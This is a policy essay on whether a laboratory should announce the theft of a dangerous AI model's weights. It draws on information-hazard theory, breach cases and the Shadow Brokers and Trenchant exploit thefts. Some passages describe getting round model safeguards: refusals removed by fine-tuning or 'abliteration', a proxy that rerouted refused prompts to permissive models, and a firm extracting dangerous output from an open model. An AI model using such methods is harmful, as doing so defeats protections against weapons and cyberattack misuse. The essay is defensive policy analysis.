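# Whether announcing the theft of a dangerous AI model helps attackers more than defenders

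## What would be announced, and how can a true announcement do harm?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns in training. Anyone who has the weights, a modest amount of code and enough computing hardware can run the model without its developer. Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of the weights out of the developer's control. It matters most for dangerous models, meaning those that could substantially help with serious cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or comparable harm.

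A laboratory that discovers such a theft has to decide whom to tell. A public announcement would warn people who could protect themselves, including clinics, water utilities, volunteer software projects and other small defenders with little or no security staff and no access to confidential warnings. The objection is that it would also tell hostile groups that the capability exists, that a copy is outside the laboratory's control and that somebody got past its defences. The usual name for this worry is "attention hazard", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

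### What a thief gains by taking the weights

Most people use the most capable models as hosted services. They send requests to the developer's servers, where the model runs, and receive only its answers. The developer can therefore log requests, filter them for attempts to build a weapon or break into a network, suspend an account, or withdraw the model. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests.

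A stolen copy runs on the thief's machines, where the developer's logs, filters and account bans don't apply. The copy keeps its trained refusals, but they offer limited protection, because anyone who holds the weights can weaken them by training the model further on examples in which it complies. The developer cannot recall or patch the copy, and the thief can pass it on. The thief still needs hardware and engineering skill, which for the largest models is a real obstacle to a small group.

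Unauthorised use of a hosted model is a different and much more common crime. In "LLMjacking", an intruder steals the access key that identifies a paying customer and runs AI models at that customer's expense. The customer can cut the intruder off by revoking the key, a remedy that doesn't exist for stolen weights. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) cites the security firm Wiz's count of at least 14 platforms for AI developers that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026. In several of them, the intruders went after such keys. In one case that Wiz traced, somebody tested a stolen key within 30 minutes, checked for days that it still worked, and then made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The calls stopped when the victim fixed the problem. Jet Night, an underground service that sells access to leading models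 for about $60 a month, has announced several outages. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) attributes them to victims who probably found the break-ins and revoked their keys. The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, also belongs in this category, since the model stayed on Anthropic's servers.

People sometimes call distillation theft too. A rival sends a hosted model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The rival ends up with different weights that reproduce part of the original's behaviour. The developer has a chance to notice, because every question passes through its servers, and its filters can block the most dangerous answers. A thief who has the weights gets all of the model's capabilities, including those the filters kept from customers.

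### Has it happened?

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights from a frontier laboratory (a company that builds the most capable models) as of December 2025. The most widely noticed AI breaches of 2026, through mid-November, do not appear to change that. In July, intruders got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that what they reached included a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

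Fireworks AI comes closer. The company runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers and lets them train models on its machines. On October 6 it found that someone had used its internal credentials to get at secrets stored in customer accounts. It first reported no evidence of access to customers' models, but on November 9 it said that a limited set of accounts had suffered "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" (quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*). In a second break-in, on October 23, attackers compromised a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used it to run an unauthorised workload that exposed more customer data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

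Whether the attackers took anyone's weights is unclear. An "incomplete model" is presumably a set of weights partway through training. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a summary of the bulletin for the Chinese site DoNews, lists a few customers' unfinished model weights among the data the intruders reached. Press accounts differ on which break-in exposed them. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint from Bloomberg, ties the incomplete models to early October, while Инк, a Russian business publication, lists model weights in its account of the later attack. "Impact" could mean that the intruders viewed, copied or damaged the files, and these accounts don't establish which, whose models were involved or what the models could do.

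Statements from the customers that have come forward do not establish whether secret model weights were stolen. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, lost records of coding sessions, credentials and some archived code, but does not list weights among the losses. Notion, which makes workplace software, told its users that it ran open-weight models through Fireworks, and anybody can download those.

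Criminals who were after access keys most likely also gained access to some customers' partly trained weights. If they copied the files, that was a kind of weight theft, but not the theft of a frontier laboratory's model, and nothing published suggests that the models were dangerous. The case is still relevant to timing, because Fireworks took a month to move from "no evidence" to "impact". A laboratory that announces within days may be wrong about whether any weights were taken.

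The record is also limited to thefts that somebody made public. In 2023 a hacker got into an employee forum at OpenAI and learned internal secrets. According to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*, the company told its staff but not the public, and the New York Times revealed the breach. Nothing in that account suggests that the hacker took weights, but the case makes it harder to treat the absence of confirmed thefts as proof that there have been none.

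### How true information can do harm

The terms for the objection come from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper sorts hazards by the form in which the information spreads, and four of those forms matter for a stolen model.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can create a risk "even without a data-rich detailed specification". Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes it more likely that someone else will achieve it. An attention hazard comes from the "mere drawing of attention to some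 particularly potent or relevant ideas or data", and can arise even when the ideas are already public. A signaling hazard is the risk that words or actions will reveal "some hidden quality of the sender".

Bostrom argues that drawing attention to a threat can do harm because an adversary has to work out which of the many ways to attack would best serve its ends, and public concern can help it choose. If a country talks constantly about defending itself against viral attacks, an adversary may infer that viruses are more promising than conventional explosives.

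Suppose, for example, that a group sees 50 equally promising projects, only one of which would succeed, and can try five. Its chance of success is one in ten. If public alarm cuts the list to ten projects, including the right one, five attempts give it a one in two chance. A group that had already narrowed its list to those ten gains nothing from the alarm. So the marginal effect of an announcement, the difference it makes compared with what people would have known or done without it, depends on where the group would have looked anyway.

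The calculation also assumes that a group can act on what it finds, which is more plausible for some projects than for others. A group that chooses a weapon to develop can at least begin work with the people and money it has. But a stolen model is a set of files that someone else holds, and learning that the files are valuable does not give the group access to them.

### Four messages in one announcement

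A plain announcement might read, "Someone has stolen the weights of our most capable model, which can find and exploit software flaws." This contains at least three messages, and a fuller version would contain a fourth.

*The capability exists.* This message is an idea hazard for a group that did not know AI models could do this, much like the news that a fission bomb works. For a group that already knew, it is only an attention hazard. If the developer described the model's abilities at launch, it had already revealed this long before the theft.

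Announcing that a copy is outside the laboratory is mainly an attention hazard. It draws a group's attention away from building a model or breaking into a laboratory and towards finding whoever has the files. The theft is news, so the announcement does more than emphasise something already public, but Bostrom's definition allows for that. The data hazard is the weights, which the thief spread and the announcement does not contain.

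*The laboratory was breachable.* This is a signaling hazard, because the announcement reveals a security failure that the laboratory would rather hide. Applying the term to security goes beyond Bostrom's examples, which concern reputation, such as scholars avoiding a topic because it attracts cranks, but it fits his definition. The people who could use this message are would-be thieves, who may have no interest in the copy already taken but may target the laboratory's other models or a competitor with similar defences. The message becomes less useful once the laboratory has repaired the weakness.

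*The announcement might reveal how the breach happened.* An outline of the method ("they came in through a supplier's cloud account") is an idea hazard, while working details, such as an unrepaired flaw and the steps to exploit it, are a data hazard. The laboratory has the most control over this message, because it can announce the theft without describing the method.

People probably use one label for all four messages because the harm looks the same in each case. In Bostrom's second classification, which is by effect, all four would count as enemy hazards, because an adversary learns something, grows stronger and becomes a greater threat. But each message does this in a different way, so an answer to one claim can leave the others unanswered. For example, proof that terrorist groups already know what AI can do for hackers would remove most of the worry about revealing the capability, but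 it wouldn't help settle whether news of a breach encourages other thieves to try.

The label also does not establish how large any of these risks is. Bostrom says he is cataloguing possible harms, without trying to determine how common or serious they are or to weigh them against the benefits of information. Convergence Analysis, a research group that published a guide to his terms, stresses that a hazard is a risk of harm that may never occur. The group prefers the weaker phrase "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm.

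The thief, of course, knows all four messages already. What the thief might learn from an announcement is that the laboratory has noticed.

### Four choices

The laboratory can choose among roughly four courses, which differ in who hears which message.

| Choice | Who hears | The capability exists | A copy is outside | The laboratory was breachable | How the breach happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
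| Silence | Staff at most | No | No | No | No |
| Private notice | Governments or selected companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| General warning that omits the theft | Everyone | Yes | No | No | No |
| Full public announcement | Everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Optional |

OpenAI chose silence in 2023. Silence keeps all four messages from the public for as long as it lasts, though Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires. With private notice, the laboratory sends the messages only to people it trusts or is legally required to tell, which almost necessarily leaves out small defenders. In a general warning, the laboratory or a government agency would tell everyone to repair their systems now because attackers may soon have AI tools of a certain strength, without mentioning the theft. A full public announcement discloses the theft, but the laboratory could still withhold the method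 and which model the thief took.

The choices can follow one another or overlap. Fireworks notified law enforcement, wrote to affected customers and published bulletins. A laboratory might notify governments privately a few weeks before telling anyone else.

How much the objection matters depends on which of these courses the laboratory would otherwise take. If the alternative is silence, the harm from everything a full announcement reveals counts against it. A general warning specific enough to be useful already reveals the capability, so a full announcement adds only the news that the laboratory was breached and that a copy is loose. Revealing the capability therefore counts against full disclosure only if the laboratory would otherwise tell the public nothing, and only if some dangerous group had not yet heard about it.

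## Would the announcement reveal a capability that dangerous groups did not know about?

Governments with intelligence services presumably follow AI development closely and would learn little about a model's abilities from a press statement. So this part of the objection mainly concerns non-state actors, meaning criminal groups, terrorist groups and individuals who act without a government's resources. The argument has three steps:

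1. A group that wants to do serious harm does not know that AI models could help, or knows but has given the idea low priority.
2. The announcement supplies the idea or raises its priority.
3. The group acts on the idea and manages something it would not otherwise have managed.

All three conditions have to hold for the same group. Revealing the capability to a group does no damage if the group already knew about it or cannot act on the information.

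### The warnings that al-Qaeda noticed

The best historical evidence for the first two steps comes from a computer used mainly by Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, bought it and another computer in late 2001. In the account that ArtsJournal (2004) quotes, Cullison writes that both had been stolen from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul the night before the city fell.

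The files included a message of 15 April 1999 from al-Zawahiri to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. Cullison published it in The Atlantic in 2004, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces the passage on biological weapons. Al-Zawahiri wrote of these weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He explained that he had noticed the enemy's constant worry that anyone could make them from ordinary supplies. The next month he and Atif started a chemical and biological weapons programme.

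This is good evidence, because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the story. But he was a physician and almost certainly knew that germs could serve as weapons. The enemy's warnings seem to have added the claim that such weapons were easy to make. That fits the second half of step 1 better than the first, because the warnings gave a neglected idea a higher priority.

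Nobody has established which warnings he meant. One may have been a television appearance in November 1997 by William Cohen, then the US Secretary of Defense. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

It is harder to say how much of the programme the warnings caused. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. In 1998 Bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty, and the organisation he formalised in the early 1990s included a committee for them. Harmouch (2026) likewise argues that al-Qaeda's leaders saw getting these weapons as an obligation years before the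 attacks of 2001. So the group already wanted such weapons, and the warnings may only have steered some of that ambition towards biological ones.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) makes the stronger claim that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own programme. It cites a New Yorker article from September 2002, published months after Cullison's first newspaper report on the computers. The article may therefore rest on the same message, in which case it is not independent evidence.

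### What became of the programme

The files listed a budget of $2,000 to $4,000 for the programme. Al-Zawahiri thought that hiring a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest approach, and al-Qaeda found a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed. Rauf travelled to Europe in 1999, visited a high-containment laboratory and wrote back that he had not obtained a disease-causing strain of anthrax or the vaccines he wanted. He also complained about money. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000.

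Rauf's replacement was Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, who worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion of October 2001. Malaysian police arrested him that December. The Combating Terrorism Center's article, which draws on interviews with intelligence officers involved in questioning Rauf, concludes that the programme was notable for its failure to recruit scientists with access to collections of microbes.

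Other accounts describe al-Qaeda as more capable. A Belfer Center publication describes a "sophisticated" project that al-Zawahiri ran personally, and the Deccan Herald reported a claim that al-Qaeda achieved both of its aims, building a laboratory and acquiring deadly strains. The two accounts are similar enough that they may share a source. The claim about the strains is hard to reconcile with what investigators found. General Tommy Franks, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, said in February 2002 that examining more than 110 sites had produced evidence that al-Qaeda wanted chemical and biological weapons, but no evidence that it had been able to make one.

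Aum Shinrikyo also failed, despite having far better resources, including money, technical equipment and a legal status that protected it from interference by the Japanese state. The cult obtained only a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax, and when it sprayed a preparation from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, the drops were too heavy and mostly fell to the ground.

So the case that best supports the first two steps does not support the third. Al-Qaeda's leaders took an interest and spent a little money, but nobody has convincingly documented that they got a weapon. This is only partly reassuring, because the invasion ended the work after about two and a half years, and nobody knows what a third recruit might have managed.

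The al-Qaeda case is also hard to apply to AI. The group lacked expertise, which is what people fear a dangerous model could supply. Lewis and colleagues warn that information is especially hazardous when it can substitute for something a malicious group is short of. A model that could do part of a microbiologist's job would be such a substitute, but an announcement of its theft would contain none of its knowledge. The announcement could draw a group's attention to the capability, much as Cohen's bag of sugar may have drawn al-Zawahiri's to biological weapons, but the group would still have to find a human expert or an AI model with the necessary skills.

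People interested in cyberattacks face fewer obstacles to causing harm than those interested in biological weapons. Lewis and colleagues point out that even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state could build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in banking software. A criminal who learns that AI can find such flaws needs no laboratory or microbes and can start the same day with any model already available to them. Al-Qaeda's failure with anthrax is therefore much weaker evidence about hackers than about terrorists seeking biological weapons.

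### Does publicity lead to attacks?

One message cannot show how often publicity leads to violence. *The effect of media attention on terrorism* (Jetter, 2017) looks for a general pattern across 201 countries between 1970 and 2012. The data cover 61,132 attack days, meaning days when a particular country suffered at least one terrorist attack. Jetter measured attention by counting the New York Times articles that mentioned the country that day and subtracting the country's daily average. He then counted the attacks there over the following week.

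Simply comparing coverage with attacks would be misleading. Political turmoil in a country can increase both, while tighter security after a publicised threat can reduce attacks. An ordinary regression with a full set of controls showed no clear relationship. Jetter therefore used single-day natural disasters in the United States, because they changed the coverage without affecting terrorists in any other way. For example, a storm in Tennessee takes newspaper space from a bombing in Iraq but does not otherwise affect whether terrorists there attack.

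When such a disaster coincided with an attack abroad, the attacked country received about 0.36 fewer articles, after controls, and suffered almost 0.5 fewer attacks over the next week. Dividing the second number by the first gives Jetter's main result, that one additional article leads to about 1.4 additional attacks within a week, or roughly three casualties. He found no rebound over the next two months, which is evidence against groups having merely postponed their attacks.

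The method is clever, but it relies on the 2.5 per cent of observations that coincided with a disaster, and the changes in coverage were small, so the result is a poor guide to the effect of a story that stays on front pages for weeks. A companion study, Jetter (2017), *Terrorism and the Media*, used deaths from disasters worldwide in a similar way and found that American television coverage of al-Qaeda increased the group's later attacks.

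Both studies concern attention to terrorists and their attacks, which differs from attention to a tool in two ways. The first is that coverage of an attack can give terrorists a motive to attack again. Jetter's explanation is that they want publicity, and that once the world's press is watching, another attack will reach a bigger audience, cause more fear and attract more recruits. Coverage of a theft from an AI laboratory gives a terrorist group none of these benefits, though it might reward the thief.

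The other difference is that the groups in Jetter's data already had the means to attack. About three-quarters of the incidents were small operations such as armed assaults, kidnappings and assassinations, which need guns and willing members. More attention only had to influence whether these groups attacked again, whereas a group that reads about a stolen model would still have to get a copy before it could use it.

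It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the number of articles about a theft by 1.4. To test the claim about AI, a researcher would need to find out whether coverage of a particular weapon leads groups to adopt it, which Jetter did not try to do. His result would matter more if somebody later used the stolen model in an attack and the press covered that attack heavily.

### What laboratories have already made public

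Lewis and colleagues suggest that information should count as high-risk only if it provides a significant capacity for harm "over what is already widely available". For a stolen model, the baseline is what a group could have read about AI before the theft, which is a great deal, much of it written by the laboratories.

Laboratories usually publish a system card when they release a leading model. The card describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it and which safeguards apply. Some laboratories also define danger thresholds in advance and announce when a model reaches one. In September 2026, OpenAI publicly designated GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for its cyber capabilities. Anyone looking for a powerful hacking tool could learn from that designation which model to seek, even if no theft had occurred.

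Laboratories also publish accounts of misuse. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, a September 2026 Anthropic report described five cases in which scientists used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reported that the company also found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in a 30-day period. Anthropic also said that hackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks.

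Anthropic's announcement clearly advertised the capability, and the company presumably knew this. In Bostrom's terms, it accepted an attention hazard but controlled the risk by withholding the data. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company named broad subjects, including bird flu, the virus family that includes smallpox, and the redesign of toxins, but withheld the institutions, countries and specific techniques.

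Some of the users Anthropic caught had long known that AI might be useful. Singh describes an intermediary platform that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and, when Claude rejected a prompt, sent it to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, and the operator came back with new identities. The users were working scientists and Anthropic did not claim that they meant any harm, so these cases are not evidence about terrorists. They do show that people who want these capabilities badly enough will seek them out even if no laboratory has announced a theft.

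A group can also download open-weight models from which other people have already removed the trained refusals, a procedure called "abliteration". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face that returned more than 8,000 models. It also reports that Mindgard, an AI security company, got around the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, a powerful Chinese open-weight model, and obtained what it called dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Mindgard sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, and the article gives no independent check of how useful the information was. These doubts hardly matter to the question of awareness, because a national broadcaster had told its audience that such models exist and where people find them.

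This makes step 1 doubtful if the developer has already described the model's abilities. But there are three reasons not to assume the announcement has no additional effect.

Dangerous groups may have read far less than what has been published about a model's capabilities. Few extremists study system cards, and a theft would be much bigger news. Al-Zawahiri's message also suggests that repetition matters, because he was reacting to repeated expressions of concern. An announcement could add to that repetition even if it contained nothing new.

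The answer also depends on how many groups there are and how skilled they are. Lewis and colleagues argue that when the likely wrongdoers are few and highly skilled, easily discovered information can circulate widely, because those people already have it or will soon work it out. When they are numerous and unskilled, drawing attention even to easily discovered information is risky, because many of them would never have found it alone. A stolen hacking model might interest both kinds of people, and the argument that "they already know" is weaker for the unskilled ones.

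News of a theft could persuade a group that a model it had heard of and dismissed is worth having. When a laboratory launches a model and calls it dangerously capable, a sceptical reader can discount the claim as boasting. A thief who takes the trouble and risk of stealing the model from a well-defended company probably believes the claim. Lewis and colleagues give a historical parallel. When countries publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that the Western powers thought the weapons useful, and it went on to develop and use them. The weapons were already known, but the ban revealed what other governments thought of them.

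These considerations justify some caution in wording an announcement, but they are not a strong case for silence about a publicised model. Its developer already accepted the same kind of risk at launch, in return for customers and public scrutiny. Late attempts at secrecy can also backfire. Lewis and colleagues note that a public argument about whether to release something shows hostile readers which information experts consider dangerous.

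### Publicised models and secret ones

The answer is different if the public did not know about the model or what it could do. A laboratory may have trained a model but not released it, or may have found an ability during testing and decided not to describe it. An announcement that included this information would give dangerous groups a new idea as well as draw attention to the model, and the laboratory could not say that it had already published the information.

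A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The numbers are invented. Suppose that 100 groups would want to use AI for serious harm if the idea occurred to them and seemed promising. Before the theft of a publicised model, perhaps 10 of them have not noticed what such models can do. If the announcement convinces half of those 10, and one in 20 of the convinced groups is able to act, the expected number of additional groups that act is

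10 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.25.

For a secret model with a new kind of ability, perhaps 90 of the 100 groups are unaware, and the same calculation gives

90 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.25.

The harm is nine times larger solely because more groups did not already know about the capability. The one-in-20 figure matters just as much, because keeping the capability secret would protect nobody if no group could act on it. Al-Qaeda's experience suggests that this figure could be very low for biological weapons. It is probably higher for cyberattacks.

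A model can be secret without its abilities being new. Suppose a laboratory loses an unreleased model that finds software flaws about as well as a model that a competitor has already described publicly. The announcement reveals that the first laboratory has caught up, but a criminal group learns almost nothing from it about what AI can do. The announcement reveals a new capability only if no developer has already described that capability in public. Even then, the next developer to release and describe a similar model will reveal it anyway, so when leading developers are only months apart, this kind of idea hazard may last only months.

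The most worrying case is a model that can do something no public model can do, in a field where a small group could use the idea with other tools. News that this is possible might send people in a productive direction even if they never obtained the stolen files, as Bostrom's example of the fission bomb suggests. The laboratory could announce that it had lost an unreleased model without mentioning the ability, much as Anthropic left out techniques. That would keep most of the new idea from attackers, but it would also give defenders a vaguer warning.

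## Would it help them obtain the stolen model?

A group that reads about a stolen model and wants it still has to find whoever holds the copy, persuade them to hand it over, check that the files are genuine, and run them. An announcement that only reports the theft doesn't put the group in touch with the thief, so how much the group gains depends mostly on who the thief is and what the thief wants.

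### A state that keeps the copy

Security specialists worry a great deal about governments. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders from AI companies, government and research ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the most important priority. The ranking covers what to work on and doesn't predict who will steal AI systems. Some of the paper's authors also work for companies that sell AI security.

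A government that took a model would probably want it for its own hackers, weapons programmes or AI research, and would lose some of its advantage with every copy it passed on. It would also have reason to fear exposure. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that Banerjee calls hastily written, points out that publishing the files would harm the government diplomatically because the developer could recognise its own model. For example, the developer might have trained the model to react to a secret phrase, which it could then type into any suspicious service.

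A criminal group could do almost nothing with the knowledge that a foreign intelligence service has the weights. Other governments might gain more. An ally of the thief could ask it to share the weights, and a rival could try to steal them, but both would need to know who has them. An announcement would therefore help these governments only if it named the suspected thief.

### A criminal who sells it

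The objection is most plausible when the thief wants to sell the model. Anyone can claim to have a famous company's weights, and a buyer has little reason to believe it. If the laboratory confirms the theft, the seller's claim becomes more believable. The news also reaches buyers who would not otherwise have heard of the offer, and the added demand may raise the price.

But the buyers who learn of the theft from the news are mostly those with the worst connections. Suppose that 100 groups would buy the model if they could. Ten know people close to the seller and would hear about the theft anyway, and five of those could complete a purchase. The other 90 find out from the announcement, and one in 50 of them could reach the real seller and pay. The announcement then adds 1.8 buyers to the original five. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the one-in-50 figure. That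 figure could be higher if the seller was advertising widely, or lower because a well-publicised theft would attract swindlers offering fake copies.

The price would also exclude many groups. Banerjee suggests a government might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, although he doubts the weights would have much resale value when free models are only a few months behind. A buyer paying that much might insist that the thief not sell to anyone else.

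### A person who posts it

However much publicity the theft receives, nobody else can get the model's weights until the thieves publish them. Some thieves might do so because they believe that AI should be free to all, and anybody who finds the files could then download them and pass them on. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, makes the same point about models that developers release deliberately, and describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible.

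An announcement can therefore increase access mainly after the model is posted and before everyone would have heard of it anyway. Someone who posts a model on principle presumably wants people to notice, so this period may last only hours. But if the files are somewhere obscure, news of the theft could send thousands of people looking for them. A laboratory in that position should try to have the files removed before it says anything in public, but it should not wait long, because downloads made during the delay cannot be undone.

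### What the thief learns

A thief who reads the announcement learns that the laboratory has noticed the theft. A thief who had planned to wait might attack sooner, before defenders could prepare. One who wanted to sell the model might lower the price to get rid of the evidence quickly. A thief who still has access to the laboratory's network might also take whatever is left and erase the traces, so the laboratory should shut the intruder out before announcing the theft.

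The same news can discourage buyers. They would have to consider that the police were now looking for the files, that the seller might have become an informer, and that the model might contain a hidden phrase like the one Banerjee describes. Some would settle for a slightly weaker model they can download legally.

Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The closest cases involve stolen exploits, which are pieces of code that use a particular software flaw to break into a computer. When the software's maker repairs the flaw, the exploit stops working on every machine that installs the repair, so a thief who has been found out has a strong reason to hurry. Someone who steals a model loses less by waiting, because the model can still look for other flaws after the ones it has found are repaired.

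### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publicly offered to sell hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. In that case the group holding the tools revealed the theft, whereas in 2020 the security company FireEye announced the theft of its own tools.

The NSA then had months to act. emptywheel (2017), a national security blog, calculated that the agency had at least 96 days' warning that the group could publish a particular set of files, which dates the warning to early January 2017. The NSA privately told Microsoft about a serious Windows flaw exploited by EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools, and Microsoft released a patch in March. According to Goodin, in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, which relies on Washington Post reporting, NSA officials did not convey to the outside world how severe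 the flaw was.

The group published EternalBlue and other tools on 14 April, according to Microsoft's *Analysis of the Shadow Brokers release and mitigation with Windows 10* (2017). Late that night, Microsoft said it had already patched most of the flaws they exploited, Fortune (2017) reported. In May, attackers used a modified version of EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked victims' files and demanded payment. The Hill's *NSA warned Microsoft about vulnerability connected to ‘Wanna Cry’* reports that WannaCry crippled British hospitals and reached at least 150 countries. The patch was about two months old by then, but International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* notes that many machines did not have it.

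For eight months before the release, anyone who followed security news could have known that somebody had stolen NSA tools and was offering to sell them. But the attackers behind WannaCry benefited from the group giving the code away. A laboratory's announcement would be more like the August offer than the April release, because it would contain none of the files.

I would be wrong to treat the case as a clean test of what publicity does for buyers.

 

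The offer may never have been a serious attempt to sell, since Fortune described the group as widely believed to be a front for the Russian government. Somebody may also have bought tools in private.

The private notice gave Microsoft time to repair Windows before the release, but the NSA lost a valuable tool. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* reports that the agency had used EternalBlue for five years and that it warned Microsoft but not the public. A laboratory can still use its model after giving notice of a theft, so it has less reason to delay than the NSA did. But no single company could do what Microsoft did and issue a patch, because a stolen model might be used in too many ways.

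### The Trenchant exploits

In the second case, the thief sold quietly. Peter Williams became general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes exploits for the US government and its allies. He stole at least eight exploits or components and sold them to a Russian broker. According to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025), the broker says that it resells to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced in February 2026 to more than seven years in prison.

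Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* gives the fullest account of who knew about the theft and when. Williams, the executive, first approached the broker in April 2022. In October 2024 Trenchant learned, probably from the FBI, that a foreign broker had some of its code, and it had Williams oversee the employee who ran the internal inquiry. The company gave the FBI its findings in November. Zetter mentions no warning to the makers of the vulnerable software or to the public. The court kept parts of the case sealed, so someone may have warned the software makers confidentially.

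The lack of publicity did not stop the sales. In June 2025 Williams agreed to sell another tool for $500,000, even though he knew that the FBI was investigating the theft and wanted to speak to him. He had also kept selling after discovering that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians. One reckless man is weak evidence about thieves in general, but his case shows that an insider can learn of an investigation without any announcement and may not be deterred by it.

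The broker also did not need news of a theft to find its seller. It publicly advertised what it would pay for exploits, and Williams contacted it under a false name. One of his contracts promised $2 million, in line with an advertised price. If a similar buyer advertised for model weights, a thief could approach it directly, whether or not the laboratory announced the theft.

The contracts generally provided for one payment when the broker confirmed that the code worked and more if it kept working. A warning that led software makers to fix the flaws could therefore have reduced Williams's income and made the tools less useful to their buyers. It would also have disabled the tools for Trenchant's own customers, which may explain why nobody was eager to issue a warning.

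### Did criminals end up with the stolen exploits?

In March 2026, Google described Coruna, a kit of 23 exploits for breaking into iPhones. During 2025, Google had tracked the kit from a surveillance company's customer to a suspected Russian espionage group, which used it against Ukrainians, and then to a group in China that was after money. *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reported that L3Harris had probably built the kit. Two former employees, speaking anonymously, said that Trenchant had developed at least part of it.

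The evidence does not establish that Williams sold Coruna to the broker, or that the broker passed it on until criminals had it. Google says that how the kit spread "is unclear", and ClearanceJobs notes that nobody has said publicly which tools Williams sold. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, calls the explanation of how the United States lost control of Coruna speculation. The US Treasury did say that the broker resold some of Williams's tools to "at least one unauthorized user", but it did not name the user. It also sanctioned a suspected member of a cybercrime gang for helping the broker's owner, which connects him to the broker but not to any particular exploit.

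If the connection is real, it gives little support to the claim that announcements help buyers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Coruna had been circulating since February 2025, eight months before Williams pleaded guilty. Whatever its origin, Coruna weakens the assumption that tools made for spies don't reach anyone else. A state that stole a model might also lose control of its copy, and criminals could then get it without having read about the theft.

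### What it takes to run the files

A buyer who obtains the weights needs machines with enough memory to hold them. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their size, but Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up

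2.8 trillion × 2 bytes = 5.6 terabytes.

Compressing each weight to four bits reduces the model to 1.4 terabytes but lowers its quality somewhat. A common type of data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed model would fill at least 18 chips and the full version at least 70, not counting the extra memory needed to run it.

Few individuals own enough machines to run a very large model. A rich criminal group could rent them, but renting leaves records and puts the stolen files on somebody else's machines. Others might steal the computing power. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an LLMjacking tool that searches for unprotected AI services to run on. But hijacking a model that is already running is much easier than taking over enough machines to install a very large one.

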